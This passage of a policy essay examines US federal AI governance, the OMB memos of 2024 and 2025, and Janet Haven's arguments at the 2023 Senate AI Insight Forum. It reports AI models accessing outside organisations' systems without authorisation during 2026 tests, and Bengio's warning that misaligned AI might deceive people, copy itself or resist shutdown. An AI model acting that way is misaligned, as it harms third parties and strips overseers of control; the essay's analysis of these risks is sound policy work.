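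The comparison also supports Haven's case for independent monitoring. Two outside academics found the pattern by reading a spreadsheet that agencies had to publish. But nobody outside the government could make the Justice Department correct its entries, so monitoring still depended on OMB being willing to act.

OMB had little time to do so, because the deadline fell seven weeks before Donald Trump took office. A full-year extension would have lasted until December 2025, but by April of that year OMB had replaced the memo and set a new deadline in 2026. Most of the 145 systems at Veterans Affairs may therefore never have had to meet the Biden rules in full.

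### The replacement memo of April 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after he rescinded EO 14110, Trump ordered OMB to revise the memo. In a letter of 6 March, ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), Data & Society and twelve other organisations tried to save the memo's main protections. They noted that Trump had created the first AI inventories in 2020, and argued that Congress had required both the inventories and guidance on discriminatory AI. Data & Society signed as an organisation, and Haven's name is not on the letter.

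OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to remove bureaucratic bottlenecks and adopt AI faster. He merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies 365 days to apply seven minimum practices:

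- test the system before using it;
- write an impact assessment, with an independent review;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight;
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

After a change of president, an agency must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The inventories and the notes on the definition of AI also remain.

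Many of the other requirements became weaker. Agencies no longer had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, a duty the March letter had defended as a matter of due process. They had to let people opt out only in pilot programmes, and only where possible. They also no longer had to consult affected communities. That requirement, the only request in the table that OMB had fully met, had lasted about a year. Vought also exempted small, temporary pilots from the practices if the Chief AI Officer approved them.

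The list of uses presumed to be covered lost its entries on education, elections, emotion detection, child custody and the newly added adoption matching. An agency's use of AI that affects someone's access to education may still be covered, because Vought kept education in the general definition. But officials now have to identify such uses themselves, and the institute had valued the list because it spared them that work. The threshold also rose again, and a listed use now counts only if AI is "a principal basis" for the decision.

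Friedler and Selbst found that Vought had removed the words "equity" and "bias" from the memo. OMB under Biden had told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal. Vought instead referred to unlawful discrimination and told agencies to make "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst think the changes were more likely deliberate, though some could be the result of shortening the memo by about a third. They also note that Trump has rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it burdens one group more than another. That theory matters a great deal for AI because a system can produce unequal results without anyone telling it to treat groups differently.

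### How much continuity there was

Despite these cuts, Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memos more notable than the differences. The definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the inventories, the list of presumed uses and the duty to stop all remain in some form. They attribute this mainly to the memos' role as intermediate instruments, which any administration needs because nobody could write separate rules for thousands of uses, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing suicide risk. They add that some officials had worked on AI policy in earlier administrations, and that starting again would have been a lot of work.

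Friedler contributed to the original memo, so she is partly judging the legacy of her own work. Her argument is still persuasive about the structure, because anyone can compare the two texts, but it is less persuasive about protection. Two memos with the same structure can give quite different protection to a person who has lost a benefit, if only one requires the agency to tell that person that AI was involved. Friedler and Selbst accept that the memos' effectiveness depends on whether each administration enforces its own rules.

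Purchasing policy shows surprising continuity. Under M-25-22, Vought's companion memo on procurement, contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. This is closer to what Data & Society asked for in 2023 than anything in M-24-10.

Haven's optimism looks reasonable if it meant that the government could write enforceable rules for its own AI and keep them through a change of president. Her principle that a government must evaluate the AI it uses on people is still in force on paper, as is the idea that riskier uses need more attention. Much less survives of her point about consulting the people most affected. That was the most distinctive part of her argument, since even an administration with no interest in sociotechnical research might want to test software before relying on it.

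Her worry about discretion has become more serious. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not need the minimum practices, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can overrule the decision, but has to send it to OMB only if OMB asks. Vought also told agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a system, and encouraged agencies to choose people accountable for its intended results. These people know the system well but have a strong interest in keeping it running.

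Some discretion is unavoidable, because OMB's one technical office could not review thousands of systems, and a health department knows more about medical AI than OMB does. But OMB could have kept the final say over the riskiest ones. Friedler and Selbst describe how Canada does this, with a questionnaire that officials fill in to produce a risk score. A higher score requires approval from someone more senior, and at the highest level the department needs approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. Under both OMB memos, a U.S. agency can waive the minimum practices for even its riskiest system without asking anyone outside the agency.

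## The Senate AI Insight Forum: Haven's case for starting with present harms

Haven wanted a statute because EO 14110 and the OMB rules could place few duties on private companies. She made that case to senators on 6 December 2023 at the eighth of the nine AI Insight Forums, titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". She argued that Congress should start with present harms rather than doomsday scenarios.

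### The forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, ran the forums with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and wanted to educate the Senate about a technology that no single committee covers. More than 150 experts took part between September and December. At the first forum, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI met with civil rights and union leaders. Later forums dealt with work, elections, privacy, copyright and other subjects.

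The sessions took place behind closed doors, according to Axios (2023), and the senators held the eighth and ninth on the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from Schumer and 15 of the 17 outside participants. The statements are a good record of what people wanted senators to read, but not of how they answered one another.

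Seven of the 17 participants came from companies or investment firms, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The others included a union official, a specialist on Chinese technology and several academics. The participants disagreed widely. Ng, a computer scientist who runs an investment fund, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, thought human extinction was the most likely result of building such systems too soon.

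In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer gave the first hour to long-term risks and the second to possible solutions. He also asked everyone to find new metaphors, because he had heard enough comparisons to electricity and nuclear power. The organisers had asked for written statements in advance, and in theirs Ng had already compared AI to electricity and Haven had compared it to nuclear weapons.

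### Haven's argument

Haven (2023) began *Written Statement of Janet Haven* with harms she considered well established. She wrote that AI was taking jobs and economic opportunity from workers, using too much water and energy, producing racially biased results in medicine, and causing civil rights abuses in policing and arbitrary decisions about benefits. She cited research or reporting for each harm, and no one at the forum who prioritized catastrophic risks seems to have denied them in writing.

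She then argued that the evidence did not justify making hypothetical catastrophes the main concern of policy. Forecasts about technology are uncertain, and more so the further ahead they reach. Her two examples of such catastrophes were a superintelligence that humans cannot control and a very powerful machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. She placed both in "the realm of thought experiments" and wrote that they were not problems safety engineers could work on.

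Haven wrote that a doomsday situation "is, to be sure, a risk" and that policymakers should take it into account. But she put it on a spectrum with the other risks of advanced technology, so she saw no need for a completely different kind of regulation. She added that most Americans worried about AI in hiring, healthcare and surveillance of their private lives, and that Congress should respond to its constituents. That is a reasonable point about priorities, although people who worry about hiring software may also worry about catastrophe.

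Haven compared AI with nuclear weapons to show what good evidence looks like. The politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war in the last century knew what the weapons did to people, societies and the planet. Haven saw no equivalent evidence that AI's existential threat deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention".

The comparison fairly describes the evidence available in 2023. But much of the evidence about nuclear weapons came from the destruction of two cities, and if lawmakers waited for equally clear evidence about an uncontrollable AI, they might get it too late to act.

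Haven's practical answer was that Congress need not choose. Laws against present harms would create what she called structures of "evaluation, transparency, and refusal", and these would also help with dangers that nobody had yet identified:

- **Evaluation.** Developers would have to test their systems and report the results. Haven noted that researchers had tested whether generative AI could help to create poisons and biological weapons, and had come to understand the threat better as a result.
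- **Transparency.** If developers had to disclose the sources of their training data, they and policymakers could see which dangerous information to leave out.
- **Refusal.** People should be free not to use a system, or to stop using it, when tests find it unsafe, ineffective or harmful to rights. Haven thought this mattered as much for someone worried about extinction as for someone whose landlord uses a bad screening tool.

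This is the best part of her statement, but it is hard to reconcile with her claim that hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". If researchers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, at least part of the threat is open to evidence. They can also check whether a model deceives its operators or breaks into computers, abilities that the frightening scenarios depend on, even though nobody can run an experiment on the fate of humanity.

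### Whose values a system should follow

Technical alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. Haven thought it useful for preventing unintended behaviour, but said it does not address whether the intended purpose is just. A system can be perfectly aligned with a government that wants to persecute people, or with a company that puts profit ahead of the public. She cited social media, where weak regulation had let companies damage elections and trust in government in pursuit of their own goals.

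She also doubted that anyone could align AI with "the best outcomes for humanity", because humanity does not agree on one best outcome. As a remedy, she proposed that Congress require developers to consult communities throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. She said companies might sometimes have to put the public's wishes ahead of their business interests, and cited research finding that public participation improves decisions when done well. She did not explain how a company should choose among communities that want opposite things, a problem that follows from her own point about disagreement.

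Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, agreed with some of this. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he warned that AI could still be dangerous "even if we knew how to control" it, because people could use it to gain economic, political or military dominance. He wanted democratic oversight that included civil society. But he treated alignment as an urgent unsolved problem, while Haven mostly wrote about what it leaves out. Alignment still matters when the public has chosen a good purpose for an AI system, because the system has to follow that purpose.

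### The case for putting catastrophe first

Bengio accepted that people can only be so confident about a danger nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he thought the academic work he knew made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He wrote that no one could reliably give an AI system the goals its developers wanted, and that a capable system with the wrong goals might deceive people, copy itself or resist being switched off. Society can usually deal with a technology's risks as they appear, he wrote, but he thought the stakes with AI were too high for that.

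Bengio therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Developers would have to show that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training it, and again before deploying it, much as drug companies must for a new medicine. Governments could stop either step. Since regulators cannot examine a system that does not exist yet, he suggested using the amount of computation as a rough guide to which projects need control.

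Bourgon (2023) went further in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. He wanted a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. In a note published with the statement, he said governments could not just reuse the playbook of the last fifty years. This directly contradicts Haven's view that existing regulatory powers were the right place to start.

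Her objection about evidence is strongest against Bourgon. He wrote that loss of control "will result" if developers build smarter-than-human AI with roughly the understanding they had in 2023, a claim that rested largely on MIRI's own assessment and on analogies, such as humans driving other species to extinction. He also conceded that the AI systems of the time posed no existential threat. But he would reply to Haven that a regulator who waits for a dangerous system has no time left to set up an office, train its staff and negotiate with other countries.

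Neither man asked Congress to neglect present harms. Bengio mentioned fake nude images of teenagers and mass-produced hate speech, and Bourgon said that AI image generators might force his wife's design business to close. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted one regulatory framework to respond to present harms and adapt to growing risks. He called the harms of existing systems serious and had proposed remedies for them that July. Haven was therefore arguing against an exclusive focus on catastrophe, which none of these three had asked for. She may still have been right to worry about it, because senators have limited time and had devoted a whole forum to doomsday scenarios.

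Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was sceptical for a different reason. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) mostly criticised the rhetoric, in particular the phrase "God-like AI". She compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. This did not happen, and she thought it would have been a mistake to stop physics research because of that fear.

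The safety of one technology is weak evidence about the next, and Bengio had written that engineers understand AI much less well than the products of almost any other field. Omaar did not rely entirely on the comparison, however. Since experts disagreed and policymakers could not know who was right, she suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most tasks), develop tests for it, and prepare a plan for when someone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. Haven agreed with Omaar about the hype but little else. She wanted binding rules on the AI already in use, which Omaar's statement barely mentioned.

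### Dangers that arise before a system is in use

Most of the protections Haven wanted apply when someone is about to use a system on other people. They therefore work better against harms from use than against dangers that arise while a company is still training or testing a model, before anyone has decided to use it for anything.

Haven's rules would address some routes to catastrophe. Bengio described one in which organisations gradually hand important decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, until humans have little control left. A law that required human oversight and allowed people to refuse a system would directly counter this. It would do much less about a model that copied itself out of a laboratory before release.

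Her answer would have to rest on three parts of her statement. She wanted Congress to mandate testing and reporting, which it could require during training as well as before deployment. She also proposed disclosure of training data, which already concerns development. And she expected that a government used to supervising AI would have the staff, habits and legal powers to notice a new threat. The last point is plausible, but an official who is good at finding racial bias in a tenant-screening tool may not know how to judge whether a laboratory's test environment is secure.

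Another problem is exemptions. The OMB draft, which Haven cited among the leading policy frameworks, exempted research and development. A similar exemption in a law for private companies could leave out the most powerful systems while they are still being developed. Bengio and Bourgon avoided this gap by proposing controls on development itself, but a regulator would still have the hard task of deciding what counts as adequate proof of safety. Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He wanted, at a minimum, proof that a system would not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computer systems.

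### The evidence premise in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models reached the internet and then accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation.

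These events show how quickly Haven's premise could become outdated. One of her two examples of a thought experiment was close to an AI system attacking other people's computers without permission, and less than three years later two companies had reported real cases. Russell's list of unacceptable behaviour, written for the same forum, has held up better than her claim that such threats are unfalsifiable. But the events do not show that she was wrong about the evidence available in December 2023, and Bourgon himself had agreed that the systems of that time were not an existential threat.

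Anthropic's cases arose in cybersecurity evaluations, where attacking computers may well have been part of the assigned task, and the company found three of them in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The failure was in keeping the models inside the test. The incidents are not evidence of a superintelligence or of a system that people could not stop, but a failure of containment is the sort of evidence about control that Haven thought was missing in 2023, and it came from development, not deployment.

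Testing therefore looks more necessary than it did in her statement, but also less likely to be enough on its own. Anthropic learned of its incidents by reviewing its tests, which supports mandatory evaluation and reporting. But the models did the damage during those tests, so a law that required more testing without rules on how to do it securely could lead to more such incidents.

The legal aftermath in Europe partly supports Haven. The European Union has the kind of AI law she had been asking Congress for, and in October 2026 the European Commission used its powers to demand information from both companies. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test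 over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of how the rules work in practice.

The same case shows the weakness of rules built around deployment. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. Constantin (2026) also reports this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Act does not cover them, a government can have the institutions Haven wanted and still lack authority over the testing where the danger arose.

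### The Senate roadmap

Schumer ended the eighth forum by listing points that he thought everyone could accept. He called for enforceable guardrails against both short-term risks, such as bias, and long-term ones, and for federal support for alignment research (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). Later that month, Fortune (2023) described the forums as a rare case of bipartisan productivity, but reported Schumer's view that a comprehensive law would be "exceedingly ambitious".

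The senators did not write one. On 15 May 2024 they published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which left legislation to the Senate's committees. Their clearest request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure that came from an earlier national commission.

The working group encouraged companies to test their AI systems and withhold any that fell short of industry standards. It asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, to decide when the law should require testing before deployment, and to work out how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be. It supported a federal privacy law and suggested that Congress consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. On discrimination, it acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential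 for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore the matter.

Haven's main argument appears in the appendix, where the official summary of the eighth forum records that several participants thought work on short-term harms would provide better "standing and infrastructure" for long-term ones. The summary does not name the participants, so others may have made the same point. The argument had little visible effect on the recommendations, which did not include binding duties of the kind she had described.

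Haven called the roadmap a "major disappointment" in a comment published the next day in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). She had wanted concrete bills to protect people and got "a warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. She also objected that the senators had ignored existing evidence while asking for huge public investment in the tech industry's priorities.

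Her description of the wording is accurate. Her complaint about ignored evidence is a little too strong, since the senators acknowledged many of the problems, though they rarely proposed definite remedies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Data & Society board member who had coauthored the Blueprint and spoken at the second forum, was just as unhappy. He complained that the senators had not built on the Blueprint, EO 14110 or the OMB rules, and had put money into narrow technical research when participant after participant had asked for sociotechnical work.

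Omaar, by contrast, praised the focus on innovation and hoped Congress would often choose guidelines and incentives over regulation. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, liked much of the roadmap but thought parts of it catered to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who had attended the sixth forum, gave the senators more credit than Haven did. He hoped the process had at least left them better informed, one of its stated aims.

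### What Haven wrote in November 2026

Haven wrote about the forums again on 23 November 2026, after the Democrats had won control of Congress in the midterm elections. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026), she said that congressional leaders had launched the forums "in a panic" about existential risk and had produced an "anodyne" roadmap that did not trouble the industry. She blamed both parties. Her other example of congressional failure was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Congress held hearings, but the United States still has no federal privacy law that deals with what happened.

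She now wants Congress to secure Americans' future in "social, economic, *and* existential" terms. She lists laws that protect both safety and rights, good-faith participation in international standards, and steps to prevent catastrophic risk, and calls these "a floor" for Congress's work.

This is a real change from 2023, when she treated protection against catastrophe mainly as something that would follow from good laws on present harms. In 2026 she treats it as a separate task and part of the minimum. She has also dropped the argument that such threats are unprovable. She recalls telling the senators that governing current harms would build "the muscle to guard against" a catastrophic loss of control. This is a fair summary of half her statement, but it omits her insistence that lawmakers should not focus on hypothetical risks.

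Her explanation of why Congress fails has changed too. In 2023 she feared that talk of doomsday would distract lawmakers from people AI was already harming. In 2026 she blames the industry's money, its access to politicians, and its warnings that regulation would hurt the economy and national security. The new explanation fits the roadmap better, because the senators asked committees to study both catastrophe and civil rights, without putting catastrophe first.

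She does not give a reason for the change or mention the summer's incidents, so saying that they persuaded her would be a guess. The change may partly reflect the occasion. In 2023 she was speaking at a forum on doomsday, where she could count on several others to discuss extinction, while in 2026 she was writing a broad agenda for a new majority.

Much of her position is the same. She still wants binding law, expects companies to resist any rule that threatens their power or profits, and thinks the public should decide what AI is for. She still leaves open how the government should deal with dangers that arise during development. She asks Congress for "new authorities" but does not say whether any should cover a model that a company is still testing.
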